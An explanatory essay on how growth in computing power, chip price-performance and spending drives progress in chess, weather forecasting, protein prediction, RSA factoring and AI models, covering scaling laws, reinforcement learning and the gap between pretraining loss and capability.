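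Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Moore's law and Wright's law on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. For each point in the past, they fitted the rules to the data available up to then and compared the forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law did best, but only slightly better than Moore's. Exponential improvement was also common across the technologies, though computing has improved unusually fast.

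The two rules performed so similarly because production usually grows exponentially as well. If *x* grows at a rate *g*, then *x* = *x*₀*e*^(*gt*), and Wright's law becomes

$$c = c_1 x_0^{-w} e^{-wgt}$$

This is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. A smooth curve of falling cost therefore can't show whether time or production is responsible. Much more data of the same kind wouldn't help either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that the running total smooths out the ups and downs in yearly production, which are needed to tell the rules apart. Falling costs also increase sales, which complicates the question further.

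Wartime production comes closer to a proper experiment, because the army orders tanks whether or not they have become cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, studied American production in the Second World War and found that progress over time and experience from production contributed about equally to falling costs. The study covered military goods, not chips, so the split may be different for computing. It is still the best evidence here on cause and effect, and it suggests that if buyers stopped buying, costs would keep falling, but more slowly.

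### Cheaper chips, more money and longer runs

The compute used to train AI models has grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar, this gives

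$$3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$$

which is close to the measured fivefold, although the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) did the same sum in May 2025 with lower figures. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth come from their logarithms:

| Estimate | Spending | Price-performance | Product | Share from spending |
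|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Redwood Research, May 2025 | 2.6 | 1.35 | 3.5 | 76% |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | 3.5 | 1.49 | 5.2 | 76% |

Estimates of the speed of growth differ, but in all of them about three quarters of the growth comes from spending. The fivefold figure is less certain than that share, because outsiders have to estimate the compute of most leading models. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 operations also suggests that growth at the frontier may have been slower lately.

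Spending on a training run buys more chips, dearer chips or more time on them. Epoch AI separated these for models released since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for about a third of the growth. (The three factors multiply to 3.6, below the measured 4.2, because the data for each factor cover different models.)

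Run length can't keep growing like this. Suppose a developer must release a model by a fixed date and has to choose its chips and methods when training starts. A longer run does more computation, but it has to start earlier, with worse chips and worse methods. If these improve at a combined rate *r*, a run of length *L* achieves an amount proportional to

$$L e^{-rL}$$

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. Then *r* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On its trend, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Faster progress in methods would bring the limit down, and after that developers would have to add chips more quickly to keep up the same growth.

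Sales of AI chips provide a separate check on the role of spending. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures shows that spending rose 16-fold in constant dollars, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so spending again accounts for about three quarters of the growth in computing power.

People may, however, spend more on computing because it has become cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the current boom as a case of the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using for more things. Cheaper computation can likewise raise total spending on computation, in which case some of the 76% would be due to cheaper chips.

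Falling costs can explain only part of the boom. Between early 2023 and mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year, yet quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown companies a product that many people wanted, and companies bought chips because they expected to make money from them. Decades of falling costs had made such a product possible, but economic demand drove the surge in computing power, much as the army's demand had led to ENIAC.

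### Electricity, chips and finance in late 2026

The supply of new computing power is already growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs, which grows fivefold a year. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continued, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training runs would double every year. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute does not go to frontier AI, so that share has some room to grow, but it can't keep doubling for long.

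Electricity is one possible limit on the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI was drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026, comparable to New York State. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and such a site takes about two years to build. Bengio and colleagues name energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. Energy constraints had not stopped construction by mid-2026, when the record for computing capacity at a single site was doubling every seven months.

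Chips have been a tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the 2025 shortage was in the fast memory that sits beside the processors and in advanced packaging, the step that joins the two, rather than in the processors themselves. Factories can relieve these shortages by expanding, but the total capacity of existing chip factories is a harder, more distant limit. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that AI chips took up about 15% of that capacity. From there, AI chip production would fill every factory in fewer than three doublings, and further growth would have to come from better chips or new plants. Demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

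This construction depends on finance. In April, Axios put the large cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI calculated in June that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. AI developers, whose costs are rising quickly, rely on investors even more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI.

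The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 made it more expensive to raise money by selling stock. If it also makes lenders and boards more cautious, the effect on computing power will be delayed, because companies have already committed money to data centres due to open in 2027 and 2028. A fall in spending would slow the growth of computing power far more than a pause in chip design would. At Epoch AI's rates, if budgets kept rising and chips improved only a little less than usual, training compute would still grow fivefold in a year. If budgets stood still, it would grow by only about 50%.

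## What more computing power did for chess, weather forecasts and other tasks

A slowdown in the growth of computing power matters only if more of it would have improved results. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure the improvement in five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, the prediction of protein structures and the search for oil. For each field they collected records of performance, *P*, and computing power, *C*, and fitted a straight line:

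$$P = a + b\log_{10} C$$

The slope *b* is the gain that goes with ten times as much computing power. The fit's R² is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for, or that computing power "explains" in the paper's terms.

| Field | Observations | Change with 10 times the compute | Share explained |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Chess programs | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go programs | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
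| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 | error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| US temperature forecasts, seven days ahead | 18 | error falls by 0.30°F | 73% |
| Protein structures | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | 33 | success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

The paper concludes that computing power accounts for half or more of the improvement in these fields, and that steady, linear gains required exponential growth in computing power. If that is right, progress slows when the growth of computing power slows, even if computers keep getting faster.

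### A third of a degree

For temperature forecasts three days ahead, the fitted line is

$$E = 5.00 - 0.33\log_{10} C$$

where *E* is the average error in degrees Fahrenheit and *C* is in billions of operations per second. The error was 3.0°F in 2017, which corresponds to about 10^15 operations per second. Ten times as much computing power would bring it down to about 2.7°F, and getting to 2°F would take a thousand times as much. The US weather agency, NOAA, has increased its computing power by about 51% a year, so a thousandfold increase would take it about 17 years.

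Weather models need a lot of computation because they divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Halving the size of the boxes in every direction produces eight times as many. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts used boxes 210 km wide in 1979 and 9 km wide in 2016, an increase in resolution that by this rule takes nearly 13,000 times as much computation. Chess programs also need much more computation to look further ahead. If each player has ten possible moves, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead, so each further move takes ten times as much computation.

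How steeply the returns diminish depends partly on the measure. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If ten times the compute adds 242 points, it multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(242/400), or about four. The same result can be described as a linear gain in Elo or as a fourfold improvement in the odds, which sounds much better.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each doubling of computing power changes performance by the same percentage. It fits the forecasts and protein structures about as well as the first formula and fits Go better, so the gains may not be exactly linear. But returns are small under either formula. Under the power law, doubling NOAA's computing power cuts the three-day forecast error by only 2.4%.

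### What "explains" means

Suppose better equations had cut forecast error by the same small amount every year, and bigger computers had done nothing for accuracy. Computing power would still have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate, so a chart of error against the logarithm of computing power would show a straight line, with R² close to 100%.

The calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of NOAA's computing power. When methods and computers improve together this regularly, a regression that includes only computing power attributes the effects of both to computing power.

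One remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. If bigger computers improve forecasts, accuracy should rise most when computing power jumps. An appendix to the paper reports this test:

| Field | Change with 10 times the compute | Share explained |
|---|---|---:|
| Chess | 93 rating points | 3% |
| Go | 209 rating points | 24% |
| Forecasts, three days ahead | error falls by 0.21°F | 37% |
| Forecasts, seven days ahead | error falls by 0.17°F (not statistically significant) | 3% |
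| Protein structures | 7.5 points out of 100 | 95% |
| BP's wells | success rate rises by 22 percentage points | 18% |

Most of the shares fall sharply. The protein figure does not, but it is based on only four changes. According to the paper, the test is harsh because it requires a new computer to improve results at once, while programmers may need years to make full use of it. Short-term changes also contain more noise, which lowers R² whatever the true cause. Still, the range of 49% to 94% does not measure how much of the progress came from computing power.

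The paper bases its claim about causes on experiments by engineers in these fields. NOAA, for example, can give a model two hours for a calculation that normally has to finish in one, and see whether the forecast improves. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers, which they are unlikely to have done without better results. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't show how much it helps compared with better methods.

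One experiment in the paper does hold the method fixed. Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, ran the same protein program with increasing amounts of computing power. According to the paper's table, a tenfold increase raised the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. (The text gives 3% to 8%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Across different programs, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 6.7 points. Computing power still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in scores (R²) in the Rosetta experiment, although the improvement was tiny.

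The oil result is also fragile because it depends heavily on how the regression separates two enormous, opposing trends. Thompson and colleagues estimate that without more computing power, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year because the easy sites ran out. That adds up to a fall of 294 points between 1999 and 2020. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold in that time, which at 43 points per factor of ten implies a rise of 228 points. A success rate can't change by either amount. BP was also the only company left in the analysis, because ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and Thompson and colleagues distrusted the data on Chevron.

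The paper covers chess and Go because they are well-known tests of progress in computing, and the other three fields because of their economic importance. People were already buying large computers in all five fields, which they are less likely to do where computers don't help, so the results are weak evidence about computing tasks in general. They may well extend, as the paper suggests, to other scientific work that needs finer approximations or deeper searches.

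### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess allows a cleaner test because people can run new programs at the speed of old machines. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it used 480 special chess chips and examined 200 million positions per second. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) simulated 10,000 matches between a modern program, Stockfish 8, and either slower versions of itself or some older programs. Hippke imitated slower machines by reducing the number of positions Stockfish could examine.

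Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at full speed. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke's follow-up, reports that the program still reached about 3,000 at the speed of an ordinary 1997 desktop computer, and dropped to Kasparov's level only at the speed of a 1994 model. Hippke concluded that better software had helped as much as 100 to 1,000 times more computing power would have, or about ten years of hardware progress.

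Computing power explains 88% of progress in chess in a regression covering 1957 to 2019, but the source of progress changed during that period. Spending on chess hardware peaked with Deep Blue and then fell. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a list on which Stockfish 14 has a rating of 3,745 when running on a desktop processor at about 9 million positions per second, less than a twentieth of Deep Blue's speed. Ratings from games between programs aren't strictly comparable with human ones, but Stockfish 14 is clearly far stronger than Deep Blue. Most of the progress since 1997 must therefore have come from software.

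The size of the software gain also depends on whether the test uses the old or the new machine as its baseline. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed two matches in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* One measures how little compute a new program needs to beat an old program running on the old machine. The other measures how much compute the old program needs to beat the new program running on the new machine. In his illustration, the new program needs only 1% of the old machine's compute, a hundredfold gain, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new machine's compute.

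The second figure can be so much larger because programmers write for the machines of their time, and an old program gains less and less from additional compute. New software helps partly by making bigger computers useful. Some recent programs also depend more on powerful computers. Hippke found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than older kinds do.

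### How fast algorithms improve

Neil Thompson, the five-field study's lead author, has also produced some of the best evidence for the importance of algorithms. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of the families had improved at least as much as hardware, so hardware had improved more than most families had.

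On some problems, a better algorithm greatly reduces the work. Suppose an investor has a list of daily changes in a share price and wants to find the run of days with the highest total. The obvious method adds up the changes between every possible first and last day, so the work grows with the cube of the length of the list. A better method goes through the list once, keeping a running total that it resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative, and records the highest total so far.

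For a list of *n* days, the better method cuts the computation by a factor of about *n*². For a million days, this is a trillionfold gain, compared with a 30,000-fold gain from hardware over 30 years, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2024). As with merge sort, the gain depends on the length of the list. For 100 days it is only 10,000-fold, less than the gain from hardware.

These figures are theoretical step counts. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, explains that it covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact solution, which excludes neural networks. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) instead measures the speed of working software. It compares old and new programs for linear optimisation, such as finding the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. In the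 harder, mixed-integer version, some quantities, such as the number of lorries, must be whole numbers.

| Type of problem | Faster hardware | Better algorithms | Total speed-up | Hardware's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 20 times | 9 times | 180 times | 58% |
| Mixed-integer | 20 times | 50 times | 1,000 times | 43% |

Koch and colleagues warn that the figures vary widely between problems and considerably understate the progress in algorithms. New programs can solve in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve, and a ratio of running times cannot measure that improvement.

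*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found a similar balance in areas including physics simulations, factoring and some kinds of machine learning. Gains from algorithms were about 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, so hardware accounted for about half to two thirds of the total. The data stop in 2013, before most of the recent progress in machine learning.

An even split reasonably summarizes the fields studied but is a poor guide to any one of them. Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings* cautions that a few case studies are unlikely to be representative, because rates of improvement differ by orders of magnitude even among four of its families. This applies equally to Koch's solvers, Grace's six areas and Thompson's five fields.

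In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson raises the possibility that cheap computation let researchers find the better algorithms. None of these studies accounts for that possibility.

### Learned models of weather and proteins

Neural networks have ended the old relationship between computing power and accuracy in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on about 40 years of past weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in until it has a ten-day forecast. Producing the forecast takes less than a minute on one AI chip. GraphCast was more accurate than the European Centre's main physics model, which runs on a supercomputer, on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. Based on the regression line, cutting computing power by a factor of 1,000 would make forecasts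 a full degree less accurate.

GraphCast still depends on physics models. Its training data came from a reanalysis, in which the European Centre used a physics model to combine decades of scattered observations into a complete record of the atmosphere. The reanalysis took a lot of computation, but forecasters don't have to repeat it every day.

Protein structure prediction changed in a similar way, though it came to use more computing power. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and an early estimate gave a moderate-sized one 10^300 possible configurations. Older programs such as Rosetta searched through candidate shapes for each protein. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which appeared in 2020, instead learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out. Most of its computation went into training, and predicting each new structure then took so little that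 DeepMind could publish more than 200 million predictions.

Computing power in Thompson's protein data grew about 58,000-fold, or by 4.8 factors of ten. Rosetta gained 0.3 points per factor of ten on the hardest proteins, so this growth would have raised its score by less than two points. The regression line across programs rises by about 32 points over the same range. AlphaFold needed far more compute than its predecessors, but nearly all the benefit depended on having a method that could use it.

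### The RSA records of September 2026

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that researchers factored an 829-bit number using about 2,700 core-years, the work of one processor core running for 2,700 years. That record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring an 896-bit number with Anthropic's Claude on 19 September.

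The usual method for numbers of this size is the general number field sieve. A simpler relative shows the principle. To factor 1,649, look for squares whose remainders multiply to another square:

- 41² leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 1,649, and 43² leaves 200.
- 32 × 200 = 6,400, which is 80².
- 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
- 1,649 therefore divides 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80).
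- The largest common factor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

Most of the computation in factoring a large number is sieving, the search for useful remainders. Many processors can share this search because they can test candidates separately. A very large linear algebra calculation then finds a combination of them that gives a square.

Hall reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as that record. That would be about 8,100 core-years. Lu needed about 4,900 days of graphics processor (GPU) time, or 13.4 GPU-years, according to kjfriedo's Slovak article *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. This GPU time would cost about $414,000 at market prices. Each GPU did the work of roughly 600 of the older processor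 cores.

Lu used no new factoring algorithm. Cognition's Devin agents, AI systems that write and test code, helped to move existing open-source software to GPUs and tune it. Lu estimated that this made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method. Weis used Claude for the same kind of adaptation, and RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

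Programming effort probably limited these factoring records more than hardware did, although a study that divided progress between hardware and algorithms would probably credit hardware, since a known algorithm ran on faster chips. Powerful GPUs had been available for years, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis's were standing idle. AI agents supplied much of the programming effort, and those agents exist because developers used enormous amounts of compute to train them. Computing power therefore contributed through both the chips that did the factoring and the agents that helped program them.

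By November, AI agents were also contributing new methods. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a way to factor 1,024-bit keys with less computation and reduced the computation needed to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure against these attacks, because the computation needed for the factoring sieve rises steeply with the length of the number.

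## How more computation makes AI models better

More computation lets a chess program look further ahead and a weather model divide the atmosphere into smaller boxes. Developers of language models use it to train a larger network, to train on more text, or both. A larger network and more text each improve the model's predictions, but for different reasons.

### Why larger networks predict better

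Some patterns in text are far more common than others. The word "the" follows "of" millions of times in any large collection, while the boiling point of toluene may come up only a few hundred times. A small network has room only for the patterns that reduce its error most, usually the common ones. A larger network can store rarer ones as well. More text helps because a network needs several examples of a pattern to learn it, and a larger collection contains more patterns that occur often enough.

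In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into arithmetic. Rank the patterns from most to least common, and suppose that the *k*th matters in a share of the text proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*). A network with room for *n* patterns learns the first *n*, and the others account for its remaining avoidable error:

$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{1+a}} \approx \frac{1}{a\,n^{a}}$$

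If *n* grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this error falls as a power of the network's size. With *a* = 0.34, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the error to 46% of its original value, and a second tenfold increase reduces it to 21%. The second increase therefore lowers the error by less than half as much as the first. Researchers have proposed other explanations for the same curve, and none is generally accepted.

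### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that pretraining loss fell along such a curve as they raised compute, provided that they chose the best size of network for each budget:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here *C*₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute.

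"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the network 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 fits this advice, as it had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was too little text. A training program usually makes smaller and smaller changes to the weights as a run nears its end, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length and measured some losses partway through, while the changes were still large. Those losses were too high, and Hoffmann and colleagues think they distorted the estimate of how fast networks should grow.

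After training more than 400 networks, the DeepMind team concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. Their formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens is

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited text, since nobody can be certain of a novelist's next word. The other two terms are the loss due to limited size and to limited text. DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla used similar amounts of compute, and the last two rows of this table scale Chinchilla up:

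| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

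Ten times the compute lowers Chinchilla's loss by only 3.7%, and its perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.5. But the avoidable part of the loss, everything above 1.69, falls by 29%.

Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, although it was a quarter of the size. According to the formula, a network with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with less than a third of Gopher's compute.

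Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants of the scaling law fit it poorly, though the form of the law still held. With their revised constants, ten times the compute lowers Chinchilla's loss by 2.7%, and matching Gopher takes about half of Gopher's compute.

Developers no longer follow the 2022 Chinchilla recipe, because it minimises only the computation used in training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while DeepSeek's largest 2026 model was trained on about 670 per active parameter.

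Training a smaller network on more text can save compute overall because the network takes less compute to run afterwards, both for users and in reinforcement learning. With the corrected constants, a network half Chinchilla's size reaches the same loss if it is trained on 2.6 times as much text. That takes 30% more training compute but halves the compute needed to process each token afterwards, so the smaller network uses less in total after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

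### Learning from practice problems

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people write, including their mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes several dozen answers to each practice problem, and the training makes it favour answers that score well.

The method needs some successes to start from. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including a right answer. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is 1%, and the model learns nothing from nearly all the computation. A model with better pretraining therefore learns more from the same practice, so the two stages complement each other. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) similarly describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and later training as letting it access that knowledge.

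The returns to this kind of compute follow a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring it for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted the share of problems solved, *R*, with an S-shaped formula:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_m/C)^{B}}$$

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* the ceiling, *C*ₘ the compute needed for half the possible gain, and *B* the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and *B* is 1. It reaches 40% at *C*ₘ and 56% with ten times as much compute, but another tenfold increase adds only three points.

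Early results in a training run predicted later ones well, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Some changes of method raised the ceiling on performance, while others mostly let the model reach the same ceiling with less compute. A developer whose model has nearly reached the ceiling needs a better method, a better pretrained model or harder problems, because more chips won't help much.

### Longer reasoning at run time

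A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces a token. That is rarely enough to multiply 4,817 by 3,926. If the model writes out the partial products first, each step is easy and later steps can use the earlier ones. Written reasoning gives the model working memory as well as more computation. Reinforcement learning teaches it to use both, for instance to check a result or abandon an approach that isn't working.

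Developers can also have a model attempt the same problem many times in parallel. If the model solves a problem one time in five and a program can recognise a correct solution, at least one of ten attempts will be correct 89% of the time. Without such a check, the system can take the most common answer, but this helps only if that answer is right.

OpenAI measured these gains on its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). On a difficult American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, which had not learned to reason at length. Taking the most common of 64 answers, which used 64 times the compute, raised o1's score to 83%. Using a separately trained scoring model to pick the best of 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

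The benefit extends beyond competition problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) compares the standard reasoning version of GPT-5 with GPT-5 pro, which reasons for longer and in parallel. On more than 1,000 practical tasks, outside experts preferred the pro version 67.8% of the time, and it made 22% fewer major errors.

But a model that reasons longer is not necessarily more capable. GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor o3 while generating 50% to 80% fewer tokens. Better training had replaced much of the inference compute.

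AI models began improving faster around the time these methods arrived. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers scaled up inference compute, reinforcement learning and written reasoning over the same few months, so it is hard to tell which one was responsible.

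One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In this test, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task, so the gains may be narrower than the ECI indicates.

### What loss leaves out

Developers watch pretraining loss closely because they can predict it before a large run and believe it tracks intelligence. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a talk by OpenAI's researchers, they said their best test text was the company's own code, because they know it is not on the internet. The researchers also treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase in scale. According to the DeepMind formula, an increase of that size would lower Chinchilla's loss by only 0.12.

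In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on this kind of text. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity (another name for loss) of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The latest models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. (The figures are much lower than Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than prose and the tokens are different.)

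Only ten percentage points separate GPT-3.5 from a model that does new mathematics, partly because loss is an average over mostly easy tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a hard calculation, and a better model gives it a probability of 90% instead of 10%. The average loss falls by only (ln 9)/1,000, or about 0.002.

Long tasks also magnify small improvements. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 200-step task 13% of the time, but at 99.5% per step it succeeds 37% of the time. Even a precise measurement of the loss doesn't show which steps have improved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

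Capabilities can also improve greatly while the loss barely changes. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's models went from 126 to 152 on the ECI, according to a table by Epoch AI. Nearly all of that gain must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining and from letting the models reason for longer.

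Jared Kaplan, who did as much as anyone to make loss the standard measure, gave direct counterexamples in December 2026. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a lower ECI score, and in Epoch AI's table the scores are 137 and 147. Three of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models have nearly the same loss and differ in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds a pair with roughly equal losses, GPT-4o at 127 and o3 at 149. (Scores for the same model vary slightly between versions of the index.)

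GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to improve by pretraining a much larger model. It scored 137, well above the 128 to 130 of the GPT-4o versions, which weren't reasoning models either, so larger-scale pretraining had worked. Many people still found the model disappointing and took it as a sign that scaling had stopped working, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI got a bigger improvement elsewhere for less money, but that doesn't mean the scaling laws failed, since they predict loss.

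People have long complained about the gap between loss and ability. A commenter in the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* wrote that GPT-3 impressed people because it could pick up a new task from a few examples, and that its impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of news text. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool because it predicts how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects that large-scale reinforcement learning has raised ability a great deal while hardly changing loss.

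### The break of early 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published OpenAI models and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

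One explanation is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do part of it. Pachocki's post supports this only indirectly. He thinks pretraining could see many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, but that is a forecast and doesn't explain what happened in 2026.

A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could combine the ideas it had accumulated and use its existing computing power for larger training runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2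 Astra were long enough for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

The figures support this account. Loss fell at a rate of 0.156 a year in the nine months after February, or by about 0.12 in total. Averaged over those months and the two stalled years before them, the fall was about 0.04 a year, compared with 0.08 in roughly one year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's progress in 2026 can therefore be explained without unusually fast research, though the figures don't rule that out.

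Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, provides a partial check, though it was measured on a different test text. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling before then. A backlog at OpenAI would explain the difference between the two companies, but not Anthropic's own, smaller acceleration.

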